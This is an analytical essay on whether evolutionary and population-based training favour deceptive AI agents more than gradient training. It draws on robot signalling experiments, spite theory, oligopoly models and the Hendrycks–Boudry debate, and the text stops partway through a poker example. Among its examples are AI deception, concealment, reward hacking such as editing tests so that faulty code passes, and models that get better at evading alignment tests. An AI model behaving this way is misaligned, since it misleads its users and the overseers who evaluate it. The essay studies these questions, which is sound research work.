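# Whether population-based and evolutionary training favor deception more than gradient methods do

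## Training methods and what counts as deception

Most artificial agents today are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training is the search for parameters that score well on some task, and there are broadly two ways to do it. In gradient training, a computer works out which small change to the parameters would raise the score, makes the change, and repeats. In evolutionary or population-based training, the computer keeps many versions of the agent at once and uses the better ones to produce the next round. Both methods have produced agents that mislead others, including robots that signal food where there is none and programs that bluff at poker.

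"Population-based" covers several training procedures that differ in ways that might affect how much they favor deception, and people use "deception" for at least five different things. It is natural to suspect evolutionary methods because organisms competing with one another have evolved camouflage, mimicry and false alarm calls.

### How the methods work

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by reward. In its most common form, the policy gradient, the network assigns a probability to each available action, acts, and collects a reward. Training then makes better-than-average actions more likely and worse-than-average ones less likely, as *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) describes it. The update depends on the advantage, A = R − b, where R is the reward and b is a baseline, usually an estimate of what the agent normally gets from that situation. Training therefore compares the agent with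 its own usual performance. Subtracting the baseline makes the gradient estimate less noisy without changing its expected direction, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) explains.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a policy-gradient method for language models that takes its baseline from a group of answers. The model writes several answers to one question, and a reward function scores each. In the version described in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the advantage as "entirely about the relative value of a completion to its peers".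 If two of eight answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are correct, every advantage is zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update.

Evolution strategies (ES) put the randomness into the parameters instead of the actions. Starting from the current parameters θ, the program makes N copies, adds different random noise ε to each, lets every copy attempt the task and records the rewards. Then it moves θ by a weighted sum of the noise:

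θ ← θ + α · (1/N) · Σ r̂ₙ εₙ

Here α is the step size and r̂ₙ is the normalised reward of copy n. The update moves θ in the direction of noise that went with high reward and away from noise that went with low reward, and the program then discards the copies. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, replaced each reward by its rank among the copies. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, tuned language models with billions of parameters using only 30 copies at a time, and scored each copy by how many standard deviations its reward was above or below the group's mean. Both methods compare the copies' rewards with one another, although each copy works alone.

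A genetic algorithm (GA) selects and mutates networks without estimating which direction to move their parameters. *Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) used a deliberately simple GA to train networks to play Atari games. The program scores a population of about 1,000 networks and keeps the best few as parents. It carries the best network over unchanged and fills the rest of the next generation by repeatedly picking a parent at random, copying it and adding noise. All the networks compete for places among the parents, and the margin by which a network makes the cut doesn't matter. Many GAs also recombine the parameters of two parents, but this one left that step out for simplicity. Neuroevolution means training neural networks by evolutionary search, whether by GA or by ES.

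Population-based training (PBT) combines gradient learning with evolutionary selection. In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017), between 10 and 80 agents learn side by side, each by ordinary gradient steps. The program periodically ranks them, and an agent in the bottom 20 per cent copies the parameters and training settings (such as the learning rate) of one in the top 20 per cent. The program then multiplies each copied setting by 1.2 or 0.8 before training resumes. Each agent learns from its own reward during the gradient steps, and its rank against the others matters only at the copying step.

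The term "population based training" has a second meaning, which causes confusion. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses it for training an agent against a population of different opponents, which doesn't require copying. The term is best kept for the procedure of Jaderberg and colleagues.

Self-play means that an agent trains against copies or past versions of itself. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, describe most schemes as variations on one loop, which keeps a pool of policies, draws opponents from it, trains against them, and adds the result to the pool. Naive self-play, the oldest variety according to *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020), keeps only the latest version in the pool, while other varieties draw at random from the agent's whole past. *TStarBot-X* (2020) points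 out that a drawn opponent is part of the environment from the learner's side, so any single-agent learning algorithm can be used. The learner still compares its result with its expected result, but the result now depends on the opponent's play as well.

A self-play league is a larger pool of agents with different roles. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes the best-known league, which trained AlphaStar to reach the top rank of a war game that professionals play. Over 44 days, three main agents trained to beat everyone, while nine exploiters trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. Policy gradients updated each agent's parameters according to whether it won.

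### Three questions to ask of any system

Arguments about evolution and deception tend to lump together three properties that don't always occur together in practice: how the parameters change, whether the score is absolute (depending only on what the agent earns) or relative to what others earn, and whether the agents being compared ever meet. The table classifies seven real systems by these properties.

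| System | How the parameters change | Absolute or relative score | Do the compared agents interact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ES on an arithmetic puzzle (Qiu and colleagues) | Weighted sum of random noise | Absolute reward, then standardised over 30 copies | No |
| GA on Atari games (Such and colleagues) | Copying and mutation of the top scorers | Absolute game score, then ranked | No |
| PBT on machine translation (Jaderberg and colleagues) | Gradient steps, with periodic copying of better members | Absolute translation score, compared between members when copying | No |
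| Evolved foraging robots, selected singly (Floreano and colleagues, below) | Recombination and mutation of the best 200 of 1,000 | Absolute food count, then ranked | Yes, in colonies of ten |
| AlphaStar in a plain self-play test run (Vinyals and colleagues) | Policy gradient | Win or loss, so relative by the rules of the game | Yes, the agent meets itself |
| AlphaStar's league (Vinyals and colleagues) | Policy gradient, with periodic resets of the exploiters | Win or loss | Yes, the agent meets a varied pool |
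| GRPO on a language model (*DeepSeekMath*) | Policy gradient | Reward for each answer, then standardised within the group | No |

The middle column is easy to misread, because a relative score gives an agent something to gain from misleading its rivals only if it has some channel for doing so. ES and GRPO both use relative scores, in the sense that adding ten points to every reward would change nothing. But a copy in an ES run cannot improve its rank by spoiling another copy's attempt, because the copies have no means of reaching each other. The same is true of the answers in a GRPO group, which the model samples independently, as *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026) specifies.

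Misleading others does not require a relative score either. *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (Floreano, Mitri and colleagues, 2007) describes an experiment in which at most eight of the ten robots in a colony could feed at once, and robots sometimes pushed one another away from the food. A robot that sent its neighbours elsewhere could eat more, and would have gained by it even if nobody had ranked the robots. The ranking probably added little, since each robot met only nine of the 999 others it competed with. In another version of the experiment, whole colonies competed, and the parents were drawn from the best 20 per cent of colonies. Mutation and recombination stayed the same, but the units being compared, now colonies, no longer met.

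The table also shows why "population against gradient" is a poor way to divide the field. PBT and the AlphaStar league both have populations, but gradient updates make most of the changes to the parameters in both. In PBT the other members are a source of parameters to copy, while in the league they are opponents. In Floreano's colonies they were both. ES is also hard to classify. Such and colleagues call it gradient-based because it approximates the slope of the reward from random samples, whereas *Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) calls it gradient-free because it calculates no slope directly. Both descriptions are fair. ES does differ from ordinary gradient training, which seeks a single good point. As *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2018) emphasises, ES seeks parameters that score well on average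 across the whole neighbourhood reached by adding random noise to them.

Widespread feinting among agents in a league would therefore be weak evidence that evolutionary training favors deception. Of the systems in the table, only the Atari GA and the foraging robots were trained without exact or estimated gradients, and of those two, only the robots interacted with other agents they could deceive.

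### Deception and its neighbours

Everyday deception involves an intention to mislead, which nobody knows how to establish for a neural network. *AI Deception* (2025), a large survey from a team led at Peking University, avoids this problem by borrowing a definition from the study of animal signals. A sender gives a signal, and a receiver forms a belief and acts reasonably on it. This counts as deception if the action benefits or could benefit the sender and the belief differs from the sender's own.

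That last condition is difficult to apply to simple agents, because it is hard to say what a foraging robot's controller with thirty connections believes. A simpler definition that works better across the whole range of systems is that **deception** is behaviour that leads another agent to a false belief or a wrong action, and that training reinforces because it does so. This causal condition excludes plain error. A language model that invents a reference because it lacks a real one has made a mistake, but if training rewards invented references because readers trust them, the habit has become deceptive. The survey proposes similar checks of whether the signal becomes more likely when it benefits the sender, whether it recurs in similar situations, and whether a controlled intervention shows that it changes what the receiver does.

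Floreano's robots are the standard example. Food and poison both glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only from close by. Each robot could also switch on a blue light that the others could see, without penalty. When unrelated robots shared a colony and selection acted on individuals, the robots evolved to light up mostly when far from the food, while their neighbours still tended to approach blue light. These colonies gathered less food than control colonies whose lights the experimenters had disabled. This comparison shows that signalling hurt the colony. We have to infer that individual deceivers benefited, but the inference is sound because robots crowded around the food. Attraction to blue light also weakened over the last 200 generations, as one would expect if following it no longer helped robots find food.

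**Concealment** is withholding or hiding information that another agent would have used. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The Evolution of Information Suppression in Communicating Robots with Conflicting Interests*, studied robots that at first flashed their lights at random. Even random flashing was informative, because the robots gathered at food and the light was brightest where they gathered. Selection soon favoured robots that revealed less, although they never stopped emitting light entirely. This deprived other robots of accurate information without sending them a false signal. Some accounts, including part of the literature that *AI Deception* reviews, count strategic silence as deception. However, an agent can fall silent for many reasons, and a low signalling rate alone cannot show which of them applies.

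**Bluffing** is a kind of deception in which a player acts as if their position were stronger than it is. In poker, for example, a player may bet heavily on a weak hand, and the bluff works if the opponent folds a better one. Poker programs bluff successfully against people and other programs. Bluffing differs from other kinds of deception in that the game rewards it and experienced opponents expect it. A good player may know exactly how often an opponent bluffs and still fold wrongly on a given hand. A high rate of bluffing may therefore reflect the choice of game more than the training method.

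**Exploitation** means winning through a specific weakness of an opponent, with or without misleading it. AlphaStar's main exploiters were trained to do only this. They played only against the three current main agents, so a strategy that beat those three was good enough, even if it would fail against any other opponent. Some such strategies may involve a trick, but others don't, because an attack can succeed in full view if the defender has never learned to counter it. The exploiters' win rates alone are therefore not evidence of deception. *AI Deception* credits AlphaStar with feints, in which troops appeared to threaten one place while the real attack came elsewhere, and these do count as deception.

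**Reward hacking** is scoring well on the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. For example, a coding model might edit the tests so that its faulty program passes. *AI Deception* defines deception broadly enough that the receiver of a deceptive signal can be an evaluation system, such as a reward function. Under that definition, much reward hacking is deception, and asking which training method produces more deceivers becomes asking which one finds more loopholes. It is more useful to ask whether another agent comes to believe or do something wrong. By that standard, editing the tests is only reward hacking if an automatic scorer adds a point and no one looks, but it is also deception if a programmer sees the passing tests and ships the program, and training rewards the model for winning that approval.

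### The other meaning of "deceptive"

In evolutionary computation, a "deceptive" problem is one whose scores lead the search astray. Uber's AI laboratory, in a 2017 overview of its work on neuroevolution, describes such problems as "those with challenging local optima", meaning solutions that score better than all similar ones but well below the best. One of its examples is an underwater game in which the agent never surfaces for oxygen, because doing so means briefly losing points, and so misses the much larger reward of staying alive. In another, a simulated walker that must run as far forward as it can gets permanently stuck in what the laboratory calls a "deceptive trap".

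Researchers in this literature often address deception with novelty search. As Such and colleagues describe it, this method ignores the reward during evolution and selects agents for doing something that no earlier agent has done. Combined with their GA, it solved a maze that several reward-maximising methods, including ES and the plain GA, failed to solve.

None of this involves one agent misleading another, because the maze and walking tasks each have only one agent. A search for papers on evolution and deception will turn up many sentences about evolutionary methods "solving deceptive problems" or "avoiding deception", which can be misread. These phrases refer to getting past local optima and are not evidence for or against the idea that evolved agents lie.

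### Why the frequencies are hard to compare

For several reasons, the published figures can't be used to compare how often deceivers arise under each training method, which would be the obvious way to settle the question.

A deception rate is informative about a training method only if the task gives the agent an opportunity to deceive. Floreano and colleagues gave their robots a light, other robots that could see it, and food to compete for. The language models of Qiu and colleagues worked alone, combining a few given numbers into an arithmetic expression that hit a target. A deception rate of zero on that task would not show whether evolution strategies favor deception, because the models had no one to deceive. Across the literature, training method and opportunity tend to vary together, since evolved controllers are often placed among rivals, while gradient-trained language models often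 just answer a question and have the answer checked.

The choice of measure can also change the count, even within one experiment. In the colonies of unrelated, individually selected robots, the robots tended to signal away from the food in all 20 repetitions, but the other robots were still attracted to blue light in only 17. The count of deceptive repetitions is therefore 20 if misleading signals are enough, and 17 if receivers must also be misled. The problem is worse with AlphaStar, because ratings and win rates do not distinguish wins by feint from wins by force.

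The number of runs differs just as widely. If twenty independent runs all end in deception, they rule out, at the usual 95 per cent level, any underlying rate below about 86 per cent, whereas a single deceptive run rules out only rates below 5 per cent. The AlphaStar league was a single run. Its almost 900 players were snapshots of twelve agents that trained against one another, so they are far from being 900 independent observations. Even for game scores, Such and colleagues ran their GA only five times and called their comparisons with other methods preliminary because they had too few runs. They also had to compare the GA after a billion frames of play with a gradient method after 200 million, because the gradient method was much slower. A difference measured under such conditions may be due more to how much each method was trained than to the method itself.

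Finally, people publish what surprises them, and a robot that deceives is more surprising than one that simply drives to its food. Surveys then collect these published cases. *AI Deception* assembles feints, bluffs and many other examples. It is valuable as a catalogue of what can happen, but it can't show how often deception arises, because an unknown number of agents had the same opportunities and behaved honestly. Studies are more informative when they fix the opportunity to deceive in advance, repeat the training from new random starts and report every run. Floreano and colleagues did all of this in 2007, but their study compares ways of selecting robots and includes no gradient-trained robots.

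## The view that relative fitness rewards misleading rivals

The published counts cannot settle the question, so people who expect population-based training to produce deceptive agents argue mostly from theory. They mainly claim that selection rewards an agent for its standing relative to the others, regardless of its absolute score. An agent can improve its standing by doing better or by making its rivals do worse, and rivals with false beliefs usually do worse. Biologists and economists worked out the mathematics for animals and firms between 1970 and 1989. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, made the best-known evolutionary argument about AI in 2023.

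### Natural selection among AIs

Hendrycks's argument has two premises: that natural selection may become a dominant force in how AI develops, and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. "Selfish" here refers only to behaviour, specifically an agent spreading its own design at the expense of others. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, stresses that such behaviour requires no malicious intent.

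For the first premise Hendrycks relies on three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later individuals must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. AI agents differ from one another, developers build new ones by copying, adjusting or imitating old ones, and some designs reach far more users than others. None of this requires genes. The Price equation, a general description of how a trait changes under selection, has a simple form when copies resemble their originals exactly:

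Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is how much of the trait an agent has, w is the number of copies it leaves, and a bar marks an average. If the trait is deceptiveness, its average rises when the more deceptive agents leave more copies and falls when they leave fewer.

Hendrycks gives several reasons to expect deception to increase. A product that only appears useful can win customers just as a useful one does. People who train a model by approving its answers reward what they believe to be true, so where they are mistaken, they reward a false answer over a correct one. Weaker constraints also give an agent more options. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law can do everything a strictly law-abiding agent can, and its extra options will sometimes give it an advantage. Competition between companies or militaries then pushes even careful developers towards the more effective agent. *An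 Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* states that "Amoral competition can select for traits that we think are immoral." Hendrycks grants that evolution sometimes produces cooperation, as in ants, but argues that the conditions of AI development are different. The 2025 report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Lewis Hammond and many co-authors, also lists selection pressures among seven factors that make groups of AI agents risky.

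In most of these examples, the agent deceives a user or an owner, who decides which agents spread. This deception raises the agent's own score, and would do so even if the agent had no competitors and only had to pass a fixed threshold. Relative fitness adds a separate, less obvious incentive to mislead competitors, even when doing so lowers the deceiver's own score.

### The arithmetic of spite

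The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in 1970 that evolution can favour an animal that harms itself to harm another, and called such behaviour spite. Mark Schaffer, an economist, extended the idea to finite populations generally in 1988 and to competing firms in 1989. *Convergence in Finite Cournot Oligopoly with Social and Individual Learning* (Vallee and Yildizoglu, 2007) repeats Schaffer's condition for spite, which is that the actor must lose less than the average member of the rest of the population.

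To see what this implies for deception, take N agents that all earn the same, and let one of them begin to mislead k of the others. The attempt costs the deceiver c, and each victim loses h. The deceiver is now c below the old common payoff. The victims' total loss, kh, is spread over N − 1 agents, so the mean of the others has fallen by kh/(N − 1). If strategies spread when they earn more than the mean of the others, this one spreads when

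kh/(N − 1) > c.

With a single victim, the condition is h/(N − 1) > c. Suppose the deceiver loses 1 by misleading one rival, and the rival loses 5. The deception then raises the deceiver's relative fitness in a population of five or fewer, leaves it unchanged at six, and lowers it in anything larger. If the deceiver can mislead all its rivals at once for the same loss, k equals N − 1 and the condition becomes h > c for any population size. A false broadcast can therefore benefit the deceiver in a large population where a lie told to one rival would not. Under absolute payoff, neither would benefit the deceiver, because both only reduce its own payoff.

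Deception often also brings the deceiver a direct gain, g. Selection on absolute payoff then favours deception when g > c, while selection on relative fitness favours it when g + kh/(N − 1) > c. Selection on relative fitness can therefore favour deception that lowers the deceiver's own payoff, and the size of this extra incentive depends on the share of competitors the deceiver can reach. The foraging robots described earlier met so few of their competitors that, without a direct gain, a false signal would be favoured only if each neighbour lost more than 111 times as much as the signaller.

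The extra incentive usually fades as populations grow. Neill (2004), in *Evolutionary stability for large populations*, describes Schaffer's result for the hawk–dove game, in which two animals contest a resource and each either fights for it (hawk) or gives way (dove). Selection in a finite population settles on more hawkish play than in an infinite one, and the difference shrinks to zero as the population grows.

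Harming rivals can still give a newcomer an advantage in a large population if it doesn't lower the newcomer's own payoff. In one of Neill's examples, everybody earns 2 from meeting an ordinary member of the population, but an ordinary member who meets a newcomer earns 0. In a population of 101 where each plays all the others, a lone newcomer averages 2 and everyone else averages 1.98. The newcomer would be slightly ahead in a population of any finite size. Its advantage disappears once there are three newcomers, because they do badly against one another. This exception matters more for deception than for fighting, because false signals can take very little effort.

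The same arithmetic applies to silence. Suppose an honest signal leaves the sender's own payoff unchanged but is worth b to each of k rivals. Sending it lowers the sender's relative fitness by kb/(N − 1), which gives the sender a reason to keep quiet that it would not have if it were scored on absolute payoff. Concealment may therefore follow more directly from relative fitness than lying does, since it doesn't require a false signal or a rival who believes one.

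Some biologists object to calling any of this spite. If fitness means the number of offspring that survive to adulthood, an animal that harms its competitors at random benefits by leaving more room for its own young. These biologists reserve the word for harm aimed at individuals less closely related to the actor than the rest of the population is. For artificial agents, the disagreement is mostly about which quantity to count, since the deceiver receives a lower payoff but is copied more, and selection depends only on the copies.

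### Two firms with two different scores

Economists usually illustrate the effect with firms that choose how much to produce. Suppose two firms sell the same good at a price of 100 minus their combined output, and each unit costs 10 to make. The first firm's profit is (90 − q₁ − q₂)q₁, where q₁ and q₂ are the two firms' outputs. It maximises this profit by producing (90 − q₂)/2, and the second firm likewise maximises its profit by producing (90 − q₁)/2. Both conditions hold when each firm produces 30 units. The price is then 40 and each firm earns 900. This is the Cournot–Nash equilibrium, where neither firm can raise its profit by changing only its own output.

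If each firm now maximises its lead over the other, the first firm maximises (90 − q₁ − q₂)(q₁ − q₂), which multiplies out to 90q₁ − q₁² − 90q₂ + q₂². The terms containing q₁ are largest at q₁ = 45, whatever the other firm produces. Both firms therefore produce 45, the price falls to 10, and neither makes any profit. Economists call this the Walrasian or competitive equilibrium, in which the price equals the cost of one more unit.

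Selection can move the firms from the first outcome to the second in small steps. If one firm increases its output from 30 units to 31, the price drops to 39. It then earns 899, which is 1 less than before, while its rival earns 870, which is 30 less. If it goes straight to 45 units, it earns 675 and its rival earns 450. A process that copies the more profitable firm will therefore copy the one that expanded, and once both produce 45 units, they earn nothing.

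*Evolutionarily Stable Strategies* (Ireland, 2006) distinguishes between a deviating firm that has to beat only the firms in its own market and one that has to beat the average of a larger set, which includes firms in separate, similar markets that its output does not affect. Applying Ireland's condition to the duopoly above gives an output of 90/(3 − 1/(N − 1)) per firm, where N is the total number of firms in the comparison.

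| Firms in the comparison, two to a market | Output of each | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45 | 0 |
| 4 | 33.75 | 759 |
| 10 | 31.2 | 863 |
| 100 | 30.1 | 897 |
| No limit | 30 | 900 |

Adding one separate market removes three quarters of the overproduction. With fifty markets, the firms behave almost as if they cared only about their own profit. Strong spite therefore requires a small group of competitors who nearly all affect one another. The extreme case is a contest that one side must lose, because each side's absolute payoff already depends on how it does relative to the other.

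### One genetic algorithm across firms, or one inside each

The duopoly calculation does not model how the firms learn. Vriend (2000), in *An Illustration of the Essential Difference between Individual and Social Learning*, simulated firms in this kind of market and used a genetic algorithm in two ways. In the social version, each firm had one production rule, and a single algorithm worked on all the firms' rules. It tended to copy the rules of higher-earning firms, then recombined and mutated them. In the individual version, each firm had its own collection of rules and its own genetic algorithm. A rule competed only with other rules in the same firm, and the firms used their collections for 100 periods before the algorithms revised them.

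The single algorithm took the market to the competitive equilibrium, and the separate algorithms took it to the Cournot–Nash equilibrium. Both versions evolved their rules by selection and mutation, but they differed in whether a rule could spread by making another firm's rule look worse. Vriend attributes the different outcomes to the spite effect. This counts against the idea that evolutionary updating is harmful in itself, because the separate algorithms were just as evolutionary. In *On Two Types of GA-Learning*, Vriend (2002) remarks that researchers often neglect the distinction between the two versions. A recent simulation, *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), evolves prompts for language-model agents instead of production rules.

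Other economists disputed Vriend's result for individual learning. Jasmina Arifovic had reported in 1994 that social and individual learning both led to the competitive equilibrium. In *Revisiting Individual Evolutionary Learning in the Cobweb Model*, Arifovic and Maschek (2006) varied the algorithm and the economic model. They traced the Cournot–Nash outcome to the combination of two of Vriend's choices, the way firms evaluated their rules and a particular cost function, but the result for social learning still held. *On social learning and robust evolutionary algorithm design in the cournot oligopoly* raises the broader concern that economists often take the algorithm's settings directly from the economic model, which may hinder the search.

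Vallee and Yildizoglu explain why individual learning gives such different results. Arifovic's firms scored every rule in their collection, including the ones they had not used, at the previous period's price. A firm that does this overlooks that producing more would lower the price. It keeps expanding as long as the price exceeds the cost of another unit, so it reaches the competitive outcome without comparing itself with other firms. A firm that has to try each rule in the market and record the actual profit can discover its effect on the price, and it then restricts its output.

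Their simulations had 20 firms. Each firm would produce 8.70 units at the Cournot–Nash equilibrium and 9.09 at the competitive equilibrium. That small difference in output cuts each firm's profit from about 151 to about 83. They ran each configuration 25 times, for 300 generations. When firms scored their rules at the old price, the market price went quickly to the competitive level in every run. When firms scored rules by actual profit, the price generally settled near the Cournot–Nash level if the rules stayed in use for 50 or 100 periods between revisions. The firms had difficulty reaching that level if the algorithm revised the rules after every period. One variant, in which firms always played the rule that looked best, tended to overshoot and produce too little.

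These runs started with rules between roughly 8.6 and 9.2 units, so they show which of two nearby outcomes the firms drift towards, but not where the firms would end up from an arbitrary start. Vallee and Yildizoglu relied on a derivation for social learning. In their 2009 journal version, *Convergence in the finite Cournot oligopoly with social and individual learning*, they again conclude that social learning leads to the competitive equilibrium and that individual learning can reach the Cournot–Nash equilibrium if firms can discover how their output affects the price.

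The episode supports the claim that relative scoring can make agents harm one another, since even the critics reproduced that part. But the cause is easy to misdiagnose, because firms that scored their rules at an old price overproduced just as much as firms under the spite effect. Likewise, finding deceivers in an evolved population does not show that relative fitness produced them. To show that, one would have to change only the set of agents in the comparison, as Vriend tried to do.

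### Copying only the top scorers

So far the test has been whether an agent beats the mean of the others. Ireland gives an example in which a firm passes this test while losing money. Two firms in one market earn −1 and −10, and two firms in another market earn 2 each. The firm earning −1 beats the mean of the other three, which is −2. Ireland doubts that healthy firms elsewhere would imitate a bankrupt one. Many genetic algorithms wouldn't select it either, because they rank the agents and keep only the best, and this firm ranks third out of four.

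Keeping only the best agents creates a different incentive, to gamble. In an invented example, a program scores each of 100 agents on a single trial. Eighty are honest and always score 10. The other twenty try to deceive someone, which succeeds with probability 0.6. They score 14 if they succeed and 2 if they fail. Deceivers average 9.2, less than the honest agents' 10.

In a typical round, 12 of the 20 deceivers succeed and take the top 12 places. If the program copies the top 20, honest agents get the remaining eight places, and deceivers rise from 20 to 60 per cent of the population. If the odds stay the same, about 36 deceivers succeed in the next round and take all 20 places. No honest agents remain after two rounds, and the population's average score has fallen from 9.84 to 9.2. If the program had instead given each agent copies in proportion to its score, the deceivers' share would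 have fallen from 20 to about 19 per cent in the first round.

Giving each agent more trials weakens the effect, but a few trials are not enough. Over ten trials, a deceiver needs at least seven successes to average more than 10. This happens 38 per cent of the time, so deceivers would still take about 38 per cent of the places. Over 100 trials, the chance of averaging more than 10 falls to about 9 per cent, and the deceivers' share would halve in one round. Over 1,000 trials, the chance is practically zero.

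This mechanism works even if the ranked agents never meet or harm one another, since the victim of the deception could be a customer or an examiner. The same cut would favour any risky policy with a high enough peak reward. Deception is a plausible candidate because it often earns a high reward when others believe it and a low one when they notice it. In this example, a policy gradient that follows the average reward would discourage deception, because deceptive actions do worse than honest ones on average. But a developer who trains ten models by gradient and releases the one with the best score on a short test is also selecting a top scorer, and could be choosing a risky policy that got lucky.

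### When ranking gives no reason to mislead

For agents that never interact, such as the Atari networks, k is zero, so the inequality compares only what the deceiver itself gains with what it loses.

Relative comparison can even favour restraint. Dixon (2000) models an economy in which firms compete in separate markets, but capital markets press every firm to earn at least the average profit of the whole economy. Firms tend to end up colluding without any agreement between them. In the duopoly above, two firms that each limit output to 22.5 units earn 1,012.50 apiece, while two firms that each produce 45 units earn nothing. The second pair falls below the economy-wide average and has to change its behaviour. Each firm is still judged relative to others, but harming a direct rival no longer protects it if their whole market falls below the average.

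An agent can also harm a rival without deceiving it. A firm that floods the market does so openly, and its competitor can still lose money. Relative fitness rewards any harm that lowers the agent's own score by a small enough amount. It favours deception over pushing, blocking or overproducing only if deception does more damage relative to what the agent loses by it. Sending false signals often lowers the sender's score very little, but the signals work only on rivals that respond to them. If responding to a signal lowers an agent's score, selection will also favour rivals that ignore it, and h shrinks. Deceivers can therefore keep their advantage only while signals are accurate often enough to be worth following, or while the receivers are slow to adapt.

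### Breeders and ecosystems

Hendrycks's critics mostly dispute the step from natural selection to selfishness. In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), a philosophical reply, Boudry and Friederich argue that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. When people decide which variants reproduce, as in breeding dogs or maize, the results depend on what the breeders want. Companies, regulators and customers mostly want obedient, helpful AI systems. In terms of the Price equation, deceptive systems would leave fewer copies because people would discard or retrain them.

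The critics accept that selection is powerful. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Maarten Boudry's magazine version of the argument, calls selection "a proven mechanism for producing selfish and aggressive creatures". Boudry would expect selfish traits to evolve if AI systems went feral, his term for beginning to copy themselves without human supervision.

In *Evolvable AI* (2026), the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. They do not claim, as Hendrycks does, that AI development is already Darwinian in the dangerous sense, but they think it is moving that way. Boudry quotes their objections and answers each of them in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*

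One objection is that no single breeder is in charge. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose parameters are public, and people select for different things. A platform may favour whatever holds attention, and an attacker may favour whatever gets past a filter. Boudry replies that thousands of breeders with different tastes are still breeders, and that their variety makes it less likely that all systems will become selfish in the same way. If someone breeds a harmful system, the harm comes from that person's aims and not from blind evolution. This is a reasonable answer about who is responsible, but it is less reassuring about deception, because a platform that selects for attention can end up with agents that mislead its users even if no one at the company wanted that.

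Müller and colleagues also say that domestication is a poor comparison. Farmers selected animals for milk or fur, traits with little bearing on whether people could control them, while developers select AI systems for cognitive ability. Boudry replies that chess programs have become far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only make moves on a board and cannot tell its developers anything false, so its controllability is weak evidence about systems that talk to the people who evaluate them.

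The two sides also interpret current systems differently. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a program that picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version, and tests the result. Müller and colleagues see it as a step towards an ecosystem, while Boudry points out that people chose the coding tests that largely decide which agents reproduce. Boudry has the stronger argument about misleading rivals, because an agent that repairs software by itself has no rival it could mislead, though it might still gain by fooling the test.

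In *Reply to Boudry*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay measures against serious or irreversible damage. They also maintain that deception already emerges from training. Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that precaution also has downsides and that language models only appear to deceive. Boudry argues that in biology, how common a deceiver becomes depends on whether its deception succeeds, whereas a deployed model's propagation does not depend on fooling anyone. Boudry attributes models' deceptive text to their having learned from text that people wrote.

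That may well explain many individual cases, but it is too strict as a general rule, since a training process can reinforce a behaviour because it misleads people without making whole models compete to survive. This happens when a model earns more reward during training because a rater believes a false answer. A deployed model may no longer change, but if its developer uses customers' ratings to train the next version, those ratings can again reinforce misleading answers.

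The two sides disagree less about what should be done than their exchange suggests. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller and colleagues want humans to keep complete, centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems. Boudry would ban the release of self-replicating agents.

Researchers still disagree about whether human efforts to weed out deceptive systems work. Boudry cites a trend of newer models scoring better on alignment tests, and says this is domestication working as intended. Müller and colleagues compare imperfect control to antibiotics, which kill most bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply. Because alignment tests register only the deception they can detect, scores would improve whether developers were selecting models that deceive less or models that are harder to catch.

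## The view that the game matters and the update rule does not

Hendrycks and the critics disagree about who controls selection, but both expect unsupervised selection to favour selfish agents. Game theorists usually start from the payoffs instead. They expect any learner that improves its payoff to start misleading opponents if that raises the payoff and to stop if it doesn't, whether it learns by gradient descent or by copying and mutation. On this view, the foraging robots sent false signals because food was scarce and their lights were visible, and gradient-trained robots in the same arena should end up doing the same.

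### A three-card game that rewards bluffing

Kuhn's *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* works out every optimal strategy for a three-card poker game. *Effective Short-Term Opponent Exploitation in Simplified Poker* (Hoehn, Southey and colleagues, 2005) calls the cards jack, queen and king, with the king highest. Two players each put one chip in the pot (the ante) and draw a card, and nobody sees the third. Player 1 bets one more chip or passes. After a bet, player 2 calls by matching it or folds and gives up the pot. After a pass, player 2 may bet, and player 1 must then call or fold. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

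Suppose player 1 has passed with a queen and player 2 bets. Player 2 bets every king, and bets a jack with probability x. If player 1 folds, they lose 1. Calling wins 2 against a jack and loses 2 against a king, for an expected payoff of (2x − 2)/(x + 1), which equals −1 when x = 1/3. If player 2 bluffs less often than that, player 1 should fold every queen, which makes extra bluffs profitable. If player 2 bluffs more often, player 1 should call with every queen, and the bluffs lose money. In equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, player 2 therefore bets a jack one time in three.

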